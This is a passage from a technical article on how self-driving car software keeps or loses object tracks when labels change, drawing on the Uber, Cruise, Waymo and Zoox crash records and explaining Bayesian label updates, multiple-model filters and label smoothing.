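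The drawback is needless slowing after a false alarm. If gentle slowing means 2 metres per second squared and firm braking means 7, a single false frame takes less than half a mile per hour off the car's speed. Three false frames in a row make the car brake firmly for 0.6 seconds and slow gently for another 0.7, losing up to 12.5 mph. With a counter that released the brakes at the first clear frame, the car would lose about 1.6 mph. Designers can reduce the loss by making the score fall faster, but the car then loses its record of real hazards sooner too.

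Autoware uses a rule of this kind for objects almost touching the car. The module described in Autoware Foundation's *Collision Detector* reports an error once it has detected an object within 15 centimetres of the car for 0.2 seconds. It then widens the area it checks by a metre and withdraws the error only after that area has been clear for five seconds. This delay may be acceptable for a car that is barely moving, but it would be disruptive on a fast road.

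The score also has to carry over when an object gets a new track. If the planner stores the score under the track's identifier, the new track starts with no caution, just as it would with a counter. The planner can avoid this by attaching the score to a stretch of road or passing it to any new track that appears in the same place. Autoware's collision detector relies on an object keeping its identifier when its label changes. If the identifier changes too, the detector can treat a familiar object as new, and by default it ignores new "unknown" objects within 5 metres for up to ten seconds. It checks the lidar points separately, so it may still detect the obstacle.

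A caution score that falls slowly would not have been enough in Tempe if only predicted collisions could raise it. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of the predicted paths entered the SUV's lane, so the score would have stayed at zero. Something else would have had to raise it, such as the repeated label changes.

If the SUV had begun slowing gently, at 2 metres per second squared, when the label started to alternate rapidly 3.8 seconds before impact, it would have reached the crossing point 1.3 seconds later than it did, at 22 mph, under the same simplified assumptions as before. At her estimated pace, the pedestrian would have been about 2 metres further on, which might have taken her out of its path.

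Labels often change when there is no danger, so a car that slowed at every change would be tiresome to ride in and to follow. Ganiuly and colleagues tested a broader version of this policy, in which the car slowed whenever its detections became unstable. The collision rate in the highway runs with a vanishing vehicle fell from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent, and average travel time rose by 6.8 per cent.

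## Other crashes where history was lost or kept too long

The Tempe record is unusual because it lists each change of label together with its effect on the tracking history. Official records of other crashes describe different faults. In some, the software lost an object's track for reasons largely unrelated to its label. In others, it kept the history but continued to use an old estimate, such as that a bus was moving, after newer measurements had contradicted it.

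These faults need opposite repairs, so a careless repair for one can cause the other. Software that loses history has to keep more of it, while software with outdated history has to let new measurements override it.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, one of its cars was waiting at a red light at Market Street, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The Nissan's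 driver fled.

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's recorded data for Cruise, which released the analysis with many technical passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Koopman (2024) merged its scattered timings into one sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The table draws on both and counts time from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event | Cruise software |
|---|---|---|
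| −38.3 s | Pedestrian is walking near the intersection | Begins tracking her, with the correct label |
| −7.9 to −5.3 s | She crosses the Cruise car's lane | Predicts that she will clear the lane; accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 s | She is about to stop in the Nissan's lane | Predicts paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but doesn't consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 s | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Still tracks her as a pedestrian |
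| −2.0 s | Nissan is carrying her | Drops her track; labelling and tracking become intermittent |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead | Does not brake |
| −0.3 s | – | Labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 s | – | Starts steering and braking because something occupies the space ahead |
| 0 s | Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph | Judges the collision a side impact |
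| 1.78 s | Cruise car stops | – |
| 1.83 s | Cruise car moves off, dragging her | Tries to pull over |
| 8.8 s | Cruise car stops for good | Has detected a fault in the car's motion |

The software had followed her under one identity for 35 seconds when the Nissan hit her. It lost her while she was tumbling over the Nissan's hood and roof. The published analysis doesn't establish whether the unstable label broke the track. A simpler explanation is that the label and the track both failed because a person in that position neither looks nor moves like someone walking.

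The car braked for an object it had classified as unknown. By then it had covered about 4.4 of the 6.6 metres that separated it from the woman when she landed.

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her only if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so software that responded only once she was there would have had to request braking immediately. Koopman concludes that an immediate response would have prevented the collision, while Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her.

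Exponent's conclusion is hard to reconcile with its own figures. The Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last useful moment for braking. Judging by the published speeds, the Cruise car was then about 23 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in that distance by braking gently, at 1.3 metres per second squared. Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is better supported. They typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and would have needed another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop.

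### How a wrong position led to the dragging

After a collision, a separate part of Cruise's software chose what the car should do next based on what the car had hit, how severe the impact was, and whether the impact was at the front, rear or side. The software determined the location of the impact from the object's track just before the collision.

At that moment the car's body hid all of the pedestrian from its lidar except her raised leg, which pointed up and out towards the next lane. The track therefore put her beside the car instead of in front of it, and the software recorded a side impact. After a frontal impact of this kind the software would make an emergency stop, but after a side impact it would pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this, so the car set off again after a twentieth of a second at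 rest.

The car reached 7.7 mph. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement, one wheel began to turn at a different rate from the others, and the software stopped the car because of the mismatch. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and neither labelled nor tracked them. Koopman notes that without the wheel mismatch, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

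Exponent attributes the dragging to the inaccurate track, with the map error as a contributing factor, and rules out the intermittent label as a cause. When the software chose its response to a collision, it treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a person, so a steady "pedestrian" label would have changed nothing at that stage.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the new version would have kept the car stationary after the collision. Cruise changed how the car responds to collisions, which makes a lost track less dangerous, but it mentions no improvement to tracking, so the software may still lose tracks as often as before.

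### Whether the car should have remembered her

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car behaved as if it had forgotten the pedestrian. If another vehicle has just hit someone a few feet away, she is probably still close by, even if the tracker can no longer find her. The car had enough recent history to infer this. He thinks it should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again. Remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact and could tell it had hit a person, but it was already pulling over by then.

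Koopman quotes internal messages in which Cruise employees called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and the scenario an "insane hypothetical". In another discussion, staff argued that nobody could reasonably expect the Nissan to hit the pedestrian and flip her into their car's lane. In the recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

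Their objection is reasonable if the system is expected to predict exactly where she would land. Even if it had kept tracking her, it would have had the wrong speed, because it had measured her at 2.6 mph when the Nissan hit her, and moments later she was travelling on the Nissan.

But for Koopman's argument, the software only needed to record that a person was somewhere within a few metres, widen the area where she might be, and treat any unexplained object or impact in that area as her. This would also help in ordinary situations, such as when someone falls down between two parked cars. The estimated rate is also not negligible for a large fleet. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, and at Cruise's estimated rate they would have had between 2 and 20 such collisions over that distance.

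A car that keeps a person in its memory after they have left will wait for no reason. Cruise's cars had drawn public criticism for blocking streets, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may help explain why the company made them so quick to pull over. But after a collision that may have involved a pedestrian, a short wait for a remote operator is a minor problem compared with the injury it could prevent.

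He also criticises how the car drove before anything had gone wrong. Its speed more than doubled while she was in its lane, because the software predicted with high confidence that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower car would have had more room to stop when the tracking failed.

### The bus with a hidden front section

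Six months earlier, on 23 March 2023, another driverless Cruise car had hit the back of a San Francisco city bus because the car's software relied too heavily on past observations. The bus was articulated, with front and rear sections joined by a flexible connection.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (April 2023) describes the sequence. The bus was pulling out of a stop ahead of the car, and the software could initially detect both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software assumed that the hidden front was still moving forward and would pull the rear with it, even though the rear was visibly slowing. The car therefore braked too late.

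Papais and colleagues found that continuing to track a hidden object is normally useful. But here the software used an estimate without new measurements in place of data from a part of the bus that the sensors could still measure.

An invented example shows how the software might have detected the contradiction. Suppose the bus was travelling at 8 metres per second when its front disappeared from view, and then braked at 1.5 metres per second squared. If the software kept moving its estimate of the front at the old speed, that estimate would be 3 metres too far ahead after two seconds. The measured rear and the estimated front would then be 3 metres further apart than the joint allows. Since the sensors could measure only the rear, the software should have corrected its estimate of the front.

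Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles within two days. It traced the fault to a software release from January 2023 but did not explain what that release changed. The company knew of no other collision with the same cause.

### The towed pickup truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving in the shared center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on its right. A Waymo car approached from behind in that travel lane and touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car touched the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

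According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. The wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were at a steep angle, so the pickup did not swing into line behind the tow truck. Waymo's blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes this as a "persistent orientation mismatch".

Waymo reports neither a change of label nor a lost track, so nothing suggests that the pickup's history was reset. In the bus collision, the software relied on earlier movement that had since changed, whereas the pickup had been at the same angle all along. Most likely, a general assumption about vehicles outweighed the pickup's observed motion. The software may have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction it was pointing, or that it would straighten out behind the tow truck, but Waymo does not say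 which.

If so, the software held on to a belief despite contrary evidence, although that belief came from its model of traffic and not from this pickup's past. The Tempe software made a similar error while its "bicycle" label was steady. Two cars made the same mistake with the same pickup, which suggests a systematic fault rather than a momentary sensor error. Waymo updated the 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, but its recall report does not describe the new prediction method.

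### Cases from 2025 and 2026

On 8 May 2025 an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco, and its rider fell to the ground beside the car. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a robotaxi that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could stop detecting a person lying at certain places right next to it, and then drive off.

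This lost track poses much the same danger as in the Cruise crash, although Zoox had a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. The case for remembering is also stronger here, because a person lying beside a stationary car can't have gone far in a second or two, and the car only has to stay still until it has checked. Zoox updated its 270 vehicles by 21 May but does not say whether they now remember such a person or only detect one better.

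A month before that collision, on 8 April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas without injuries. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a vehicle that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. When the robotaxi was travelling above 40 mph, its software could keep overestimating the chance that the vehicle would continue into the lane, and plan a path based on that prediction. It might, for example, steer the robotaxi towards the gap it predicted behind the vehicle.

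The forecast persisted after the movement it was based on had ended, so it is reasonable to call this a case of outdated history. Zoox, however, emphasises that the forecast was too confident. A car that has crept forward several times may stop or go, and its past movement isn't enough to predict which. A better forecast would have allowed for both. Zoox fixed the software in its 270 vehicles by 17 April.

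In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the software could wrongly classify a yielding car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and then move the car out of the way. An August release had caused these errors by changing how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and updated 3,067 vehicles in November.

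Waymo's software changed its interpretation of the situation, and the new interpretation displaced a reason for stopping that was still valid. Waymo doesn't report that the software lost the bus or changed its label. The fix prioritizes staying stopped for the school bus over keeping out of its way.

Some records don't describe the mechanism clearly enough to classify it. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) summarises crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance system in poor visibility and reports that the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle". Only losing track would count as lost history. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes driving at speed through freeway construction zones to wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the zone, or both.

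### A log that resembled a label change

A vehicle's recorded data can also suggest a lost track where none existed. On 3 March 2024 in Philadelphia, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph, and two people died. The Ford was using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reproduces its log of the vehicle ahead:

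| Time before impact | Vehicle ahead | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | Moving | 71 m |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None | – |
| 0.4 to 0.2 s | Stationary | 15 m, then 8 m |

The NTSB concluded that the moving vehicle was probably another car, which had just swerved around the Elantra. Two seconds before impact, the moving vehicle was 71 metres ahead and nearly 5 metres to the right, while the Elantra was only 64 metres away. The log therefore shows that the Ford detected the Elantra very late, and provides no evidence that the software lost the Elantra's history by dropping the car and detecting it again with a different label.

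The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond, because of alcohol impairment and distraction. But lost history could matter in the Ford's cruise control, as the NTSB describes it. Above 65 mph, the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles, which Ford defines as those its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this rule because the system might otherwise mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and brake for them.

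Under this rule, a car's past movement helps determine whether the cruise control will slow down for it. If the tracker loses a moving car and starts a new track after the car has stopped, the system could treat the car as one that had never moved and ignore it, unless the earlier record carries over. The NTSB does not report such a case, and it found that the Elantra had been stationary for at least five seconds before the crash.

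The table groups the classified cases by type of failure, with the Tempe crash for comparison.

| Case | Mechanism in the record | Type of failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, March 2018 | Software disregarded tracking history after label changes | Lost history after a label change | Use all earlier positions when the label changes |
| Cruise, pedestrian, October 2023 | Software dropped the track of a struck pedestrian, then misjudged where the car had hit her | Lost track | Remain stationary after such a collision |
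| Zoox, scooter rider, May 2025 | Stationary car stopped detecting a person lying beside it | Lost track | Software update, without published details |
| Cruise, bus, March 2023 | Expected motion of the hidden front outweighed the slowing rear | Outdated history | Software update, without published details |
| Zoox, driveway, April 2025 | Software remained confident that a halted car would keep going | Outdated forecast | Software update, without published details |
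| Waymo, towed pickup, December 2023 | Software predicted the wrong motion for a vehicle at a constant angle | Assumption that probably outweighed observed motion | Software update, without published details |
| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Belief that the car was blocking a bus overrode the reason to stop | Changed interpretation of the situation | Give priority to remaining stationary |

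## Keeping one track while the label stays uncertain

Software can avoid resetting an object's history when its label changes by storing the history and the label separately. The track holds the object's identity, positions and speed for as long as detections keep appearing where the track predicts. The label is an estimate attached to the track, with a probability for each possible type, so a new label changes only those probabilities.

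*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a system that reads traffic signs from a moving car. A detector finds signs without naming them, a tracker gives each sign an identity, and a separate network decides which of 41 kinds it is. Misreading a sign can't break its track, because the tracker doesn't use the label.

Many detectors combine locating objects with labeling them, so they can drop an object when confidence in its label is too low. If that confidence fluctuates, the track breaks even though the object is still in view. *COVTrack++* (2026), a tracker for a very wide range of object types, recovers the dropped detections by using their links to the same object in other frames.

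### Updating the label

The software needs a table of labelling errors, which gives the chance of each label for each true type. Engineers can measure these chances by running the detector on recordings that people have labelled. The figures here are invented. "Other" appears only as a label, never as a true type, because in this example it means that the detector could not decide.

| True type | Labelled "vehicle" | Labelled "other" | Labelled "bicycle" | Labelled "pedestrian" |
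|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Bicycle | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Pedestrian | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In each frame the software first allows for a small chance, e, that the object has really changed type since the last frame. With three types, the probability p of each one becomes:

p′ = (1 − e)p + (e/2)(1 − p)

It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each p′ by the table's entry for the new label and dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1:

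p(type) = p′(type) × P(label | type) / Σ p′(type) × P(label | type)

The result is the starting point for the next frame, so the software doesn't need to store old labels. The next table starts from equal probabilities, sets e to 0.01 and follows a short sequence like the one in Tempe.

| New label | Vehicle | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 84.2% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Other | 75.2% | 16.3% | 8.5% |
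| Vehicle | 96.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Other | 92.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Bicycle | 46.0% | 45.9% | 8.1% |

The label "other" barely changes the probabilities, because the detector gives it to all three types fairly often. The label "bicycle" changes them a lot, because the detector rarely gives it to a vehicle.

If the object is a pedestrian, the label is still wrong after five frames, but the track still has five positions and a usable speed. Without the allowance for real change, the final probability of "pedestrian" would be 4.0 per cent instead of 8.1.

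The same arithmetic can combine sensors with different weaknesses. MathWorks' *Introduction to Class Fusion and Classification-Aided Tracking* simulates two cameras at a crosswalk. One labels cars and trucks correctly 90 per cent of the time but bicycles and pedestrians only 30 per cent, and the other has the opposite strengths. The first camera alone mislabels both bicycles. With both cameras and their error tables, the tracker reaches the right label for every object.

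### A path for each likely label

A predictor can use these probabilities by computing one path for each plausible type, all from the same tracking history, and weighting each path by the probability of its type. The chance that the object enters the car's strip of road is then:

P(enters) = Σ P(type) × P(enters | type, history)

Suppose the history shows the object moving sideways towards the strip. Given that movement, the predictor estimates a 2 per cent chance that a vehicle would enter the strip, 10 per cent for a bicycle and 90 per cent for a pedestrian. Weighting these chances by the final probabilities in the table gives a total of 0.9 + 4.6 + 7.3 = 12.8 per cent, more than half of which comes from the pedestrian, the least likely type.

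The planner should keep the paths separate and average the risk across them instead of averaging their positions. If an object may turn left or right around an obstacle, the average of the two paths runs through the obstacle. Each path also has to match the object's measured motion. In Tempe, the software's "vehicle" and "bicycle" paths both followed the lane for most of the approach, so a weighted mixture of them would have made the same wrong prediction.

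The experimental support for weighted paths is mixed. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of using labels on 1,637 ten-second recordings from Tokyo that include the raw label probabilities from every frame. Their predictor, HAICU, takes all the label probabilities as input, together with the object's positions and speeds, and has learned from examples how to use them. It doesn't compute a path for each type. The table gives the average error over the next three seconds.

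| Predictor | All road users | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, with one fixed label per object | 0.75 m | 0.50 m |
| One output per type, weighted by label probability | 0.84 m | 0.65 m |
| HAICU, given only the most likely label | 0.69 m | 0.58 m |
| HAICU, given all the probabilities | 0.65 m | 0.62 m |

Giving HAICU the full probabilities reduced its overall error by 6 per cent but made it slightly worse for pedestrians. The weighted paths did worse than a single fixed label. Ivanovic and colleagues think the weighted paths did worse because they trained the outputs for the different types together, so the outputs competed to describe the same movement. Training each output separately might give a better result.

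The comparison also favoured the fixed label. Trajectron++ received, for each object, the label that ranked most likely in the most frames of the recording. That label never changed, and choosing it required frames that a moving car would not yet have seen. A live system would have had to handle label changes as they happened.

Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, connected the same two predictors to a planner in a driving simulation. When planning eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 out of 1 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++, and its average time to collision was 2.52 seconds with HAICU and 1.19 with Trajectron++. However, HAICU's distinguishing feature is its use of label probabilities, and the simulated scenarios came from a collection that had none. The researchers attribute the better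 driving to HAICU's more realistic estimates of how wrong its predicted paths might be. A predictor that assumed constant velocity scored 0.72, well above Trajectron++. The experiment therefore supports giving the planner realistic error estimates, but it doesn't measure the benefit of passing on uncertain labels.

### When a small chance of a pedestrian is enough

In the worked example, "pedestrian" has a probability of only 8.1 per cent, so a planner that considered only the most likely type would ignore it, whereas one that compared expected losses would take it into account. The pedestrian label alone contributes 0.081 × 0.9, or about 7.3 per cent, to the chance of a person entering the strip.

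In this example, we set the penalty at 1 unit for needless gentle slowing, 50 for hard braking (because a following car may hit the vehicle from behind) and 1,000 for hitting a person. We assume that early gentle slowing prevents 90 per cent of collisions with people and hard braking prevents 99 per cent.

| Action | Cost of the action | Expected cost of a collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 73 | 73 |
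| Slow gently | 1 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| Brake hard | 50 | 0.7 | 50.7 |

Slowing gently has by far the lowest expected penalty. With the penalties used here, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a person entering the strip is above about 0.1 per cent, while hard braking is worthwhile only above 54 per cent. The exact thresholds depend on invented penalties, but the gap between them will be wide whenever the penalty for slowing gently is small and the penalty for a collision is very large. The planner can also change its action in the next frame, so it doesn't have to settle the label before it acts.

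Even with a low threshold, the car need not slow down for every object. If the detector steadily labels an object "vehicle", the same update soon gives it only a 0.03 per cent probability of being a pedestrian, which is below the threshold.

The calculation fails if the detector's probabilities are too confident. Ivanovic and colleagues examined Lyft's Level 5 collection, 1,118 hours of driving data from Palo Alto, and found that the detector nearly always gave one type a probability close to 1, even for objects whose labels changed. If such a detector labels a pedestrian a car with 99.99 per cent confidence, the expected loss from continuing looks negligible. A measured table of errors is safer to use than the detector's confidence because it records how often each label has been wrong.

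### Running several motion models at once

A label can also determine which motion model the tracker's Kalman filter uses. The tracker can avoid restarting the filter at each label change by continuously running one filter for each plausible kind of movement.

The interacting multiple model filter, or IMM, does this in four steps:

1. Each filter starts from a blend of all the filters' latest estimates. The blend depends on how likely the object is to have switched from one kind of movement to another.
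2. Each filter predicts the object's new position and then corrects its estimate with the measurement.
3. The software raises the weight of the models that predicted the measurement well and lowers the others.
4. It combines the filters' estimates, according to their weights, into one position and speed for the track.

The third step repeats the earlier Bayes update, but uses the accuracy of each prediction instead of the table of labelling errors. In the walking example, the person was 3.55 metres from the car's strip in the fourth frame. For the fifth, a model of steady walking predicts 3.40 metres and a model of someone who has stopped predicts 3.55. Suppose the sensors measure 3.41 metres and the typical error is 5 centimetres. If the two models had equal weights before, the walking model now has 98 per cent of the weight. This result is the same whether the detector labelled the person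 a pedestrian or a bicycle in that frame.

The blending in the first step keeps a model's estimate from drifting far off while another model fits better. If the person stops, the filter for stopped objects already has a recent position and can take over within a frame or two. The main drawback is the extra computing time, since each object needs several filters instead of one. A large set of models can also make the estimate less precise, because some weight always goes to models that don't apply.

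Autoware runs two models at the same time for object types that detectors often confuse. One pair has a pedestrian model and a bicycle model, and by default it also handles motorcycles. The other has models for small and large vehicles, because trucks and buses are hard to distinguish from passenger cars. When a label changes within a pair, the model for the new label has already been following the object.

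The pairs don't cover a change between a vehicle and a pedestrian, bicycle or motorcycle. They also don't cover a change between "unknown", which has a separate model in Autoware, and any named type. Autoware's assignment table for matching has the same gaps. Ivanovic and colleagues found that the most common label changes in the Lyft data were between "unknown" and a named type.

A tracker could close these gaps without running every model constantly. When an object's label changes to one outside the pair, the tracker could copy the object's position, speed and uncertainty into the new model. It would also have to increase the uncertainty, because a car's model may make assumptions that don't suit a pedestrian, such as tying the direction of travel to the direction the object is facing.

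### Correcting the label from the motion

Joint tracking and classification estimates an object's movement and type together. The label affects which movements the tracker expects, and the measured movement changes the probability of each label.

In the worked example, suppose the object now moves 1.5 metres sideways in a second and hardly at all along the lane. Assume that vehicles in such a place do this 0.1 per cent of the time, bicycles 2 per cent and pedestrians 50 per cent. Multiplying these figures by the earlier probabilities and rescaling gives 1 per cent for "vehicle", 18 per cent for "bicycle" and 81 per cent for "pedestrian". After this one second of movement, "pedestrian" is the most probable class, even though none of the five earlier labels was "pedestrian".

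An early test of this idea came from security research. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes PercepGuard, a program meant to detect attacks that make a camera system mislabel an object. For example, an attacker might display a misleading pattern on the back of a car so that the car behind labels it a person. PercepGuard takes the sequence of boxes that the detector draws around an object and uses a neural network to estimate the object's type from the boxes' positions and shapes alone. If this estimate differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

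PercepGuard detected nearly all attacks by people who did not know about it, and raised a false alarm for about 5 per cent of ordinary objects. It needed about five frames, which the researchers equate with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their recordings had five frames a second, so five frames covered most of a second and showed much more movement than they would in 0.17 seconds.

Attacks were harder to detect when the patterns were designed to deceive PercepGuard as well, and the detection rate fell to 86 per cent with the largest patterns. The researchers then gave the network the car's speed and its speed relative to the object. This information makes the label "person" implausible for an object that appears to stay just ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. The detection rate was 99 per cent, but the added information may not explain the whole difference, because this test used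 simulated driving and the first used real recordings.

In trials with real cars, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed the other two because both cars were moving at about 2 mph, which is also a normal speed for a pedestrian. Movement can't determine an object's label when the possible types would move the same way, and it helps little with a person standing at the kerb.

Later tests show how much the result depends on the attack. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), a separate study with 147 sequences of cars that a detector mislabelled as pedestrians, PercepGuard scored 0.781 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. A more detailed check in *VOGUES* (2024), which follows an object's parts over time as well as the whole object, detected 96.8 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3.3 per cent. But in *FlyTrap* (2025), a study of camera drones that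 follow people, an attack adapted to PercepGuard cut its average detection rate to 2.8 per cent.

These checks are therefore more promising for ordinary labelling errors than for deliberate deception, because an ordinary error doesn't also alter the object's apparent movement to match the wrong label. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes other checks for such errors. Some flag objects that keep appearing and disappearing, and others learn how labels normally change from one frame to the next.

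A check with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate should not replace labels by itself. If 2 in every 100 objects have a wrong label and the check catches both, it will also raise about five false alarms among the other 98. Using its result to adjust the label probabilities avoids this problem, because one doubtful result then shifts the estimate without deciding the label.

### How much smoothing improves labels

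Several recent systems combine the labels along a track, with clear reported gains. The traffic-sign reader by Mishra and colleagues takes the most frequent label among a sign's last five readings. Once a label has appeared often enough and with enough confidence, the system locks it and changes it only after strong contrary evidence. This raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points compared with reading each frame separately, and added only 0.07 milliseconds of computing per frame. The system never locks the label "unknown". The same precaution would make sense for a car, which should keep trying to identify an object it has not recognized.

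In *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference*, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) used videos of wild animals, in which one animal's label can flicker between species. They compared a majority vote with multiplying the label probabilities from each frame, as in the Bayes update. The table gives results for one of their trackers as scores out of 100 that combine missed and false labels.

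| Video collection | Each frame separately | Majority vote | Multiplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimalTrack | 57.75 | 60.94 | 62.83 |
| MammAlps | 85.86 | 87.35 | 88.94 |
| SA-FARI | 31.81 | 32.92 | 32.47 |

Multiplying usually works better than voting because it gives a confident label more weight than a doubtful one, while a vote counts them equally. On SA-FARI, voting did slightly better with this tracker, but not with two others.

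Results from driving data are less encouraging. In the Lyft collection, 2.1 per cent of all objects changed label at least once. Ivanovic and colleagues applied a majority vote over half a second, but it corrected only 1 to 3 per cent of the changes. Most of the wrong labels had lasted too long for the vote to remove. The detector also mislabelled nearby objects. In one case, it labelled a pedestrian less than 10 metres away as a car while the person waited to cross.

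The difference probably lies in the kind of error. A vote removes brief mistakes caused by blur or a passing obstruction, which are common when a camera films small signs or running animals, but it can't remove a mistake that lasts for the whole window. *BMCTrack-d* (2026), which identifies pigs by marks on their backs, reports that its method tolerates wrong labels in single frames as long as the majority are right. In Tempe, none of the labels was "pedestrian", so no vote among them could have produced it.

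### Repeated errors are not independent evidence

The Bayes update treats each label as new evidence. Muthivhi and colleagues make the same assumption when they multiply probabilities, though their frames were a second apart. Successive frames from a car may be only a tenth of a second apart and show almost the same view. If a bicycle hides most of the person pushing it, the detector may make the same mistake in every frame for the same reason.

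According to the table of labelling errors, each "bicycle" label multiplies the odds that the object is a bicycle rather than a pedestrian by 2.5. Ten such labels multiply the odds by 2.5¹⁰, or about 9,500. But if the ten frames are nearly identical, they provide little more evidence than one frame, and the software has become almost certain without good reason.

The allowance for real change limits this error. In the worked example, ten more "bicycle" labels would reduce the probability of "pedestrian" to about 0.3 per cent but no further. With the invented penalties, that is still enough to justify gentle slowing. A designer can also weaken each update. If ten frames contain about as much information as two independent ones, the software can raise each entry in the table to the power of 0.2. The ten labels then multiply the odds by 2.5², or about 6.

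The right power is hard to choose because the amount of new information varies between frames. Ten frames may reveal a lot if a person is turning round, but almost nothing if they are walking steadily in the dark. Movement is valuable here because its errors have different causes from labelling errors, so a detector that mislabels a person in every frame may still measure their position correctly.

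### Late corrections and real changes

Smoothing also delays correct label changes. A majority vote over five frames changes only after three frames with the new label, which takes 0.3 seconds at ten frames a second. A car travelling at 45 mph covers 6 metres in that time. Mishra and colleagues describe the same trade-off between stability and a quick response to real changes. Locking a label is reasonable for traffic signs, which rarely change, but riskier for road users.

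With the Bayes update, the delay depends mainly on e, the chance of real change. After 20 frames of "vehicle", an update with e set to zero would need 18 "pedestrian" labels before "pedestrian" became the most likely type. With e at 0.01, it needs two. Taken literally, 0.01 means that an object changes type every ten seconds on average, which is far too often. It is set that high to keep the software from becoming so certain that new evidence has no effect. But it also makes the label less stable, because two wrong labels in a row can change it.

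A delay in correcting the label matters less when the system stores the object's history with its track. The tracker keeps measuring the object's speed while the label is being revised, and the planner can respond to an unlikely label before it becomes the most probable one.

Sometimes the object does change, as when a cyclist gets off and walks. The old positions are still correct and show where the person came from, but the old speed no longer helps much in predicting the next few seconds. If the filter gave that speed too much weight, the software could predict that a person who is now walking will keep moving at cycling speed, much as Cruise's software predicted that the hidden front of a bus would keep moving. The tracker should therefore keep the identity and the positions but increase the uncertainty in the speed, so that new measurements can correct it quickly. An IMM does something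 similar by moving weight from the cycling model to the walking model.

### Two objects in one track

A tracker that allows label changes may attach a passing cyclist to a pedestrian's track. The label probabilities then combine evidence about two people as if they were one ambiguous object. The speed estimate is also wrong, and one of them may have no track.

MathWorks offers an intermediate solution, in which a different label makes a match more costly without forbidding it:

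total cost = (1 − w) × motion cost + w × label cost

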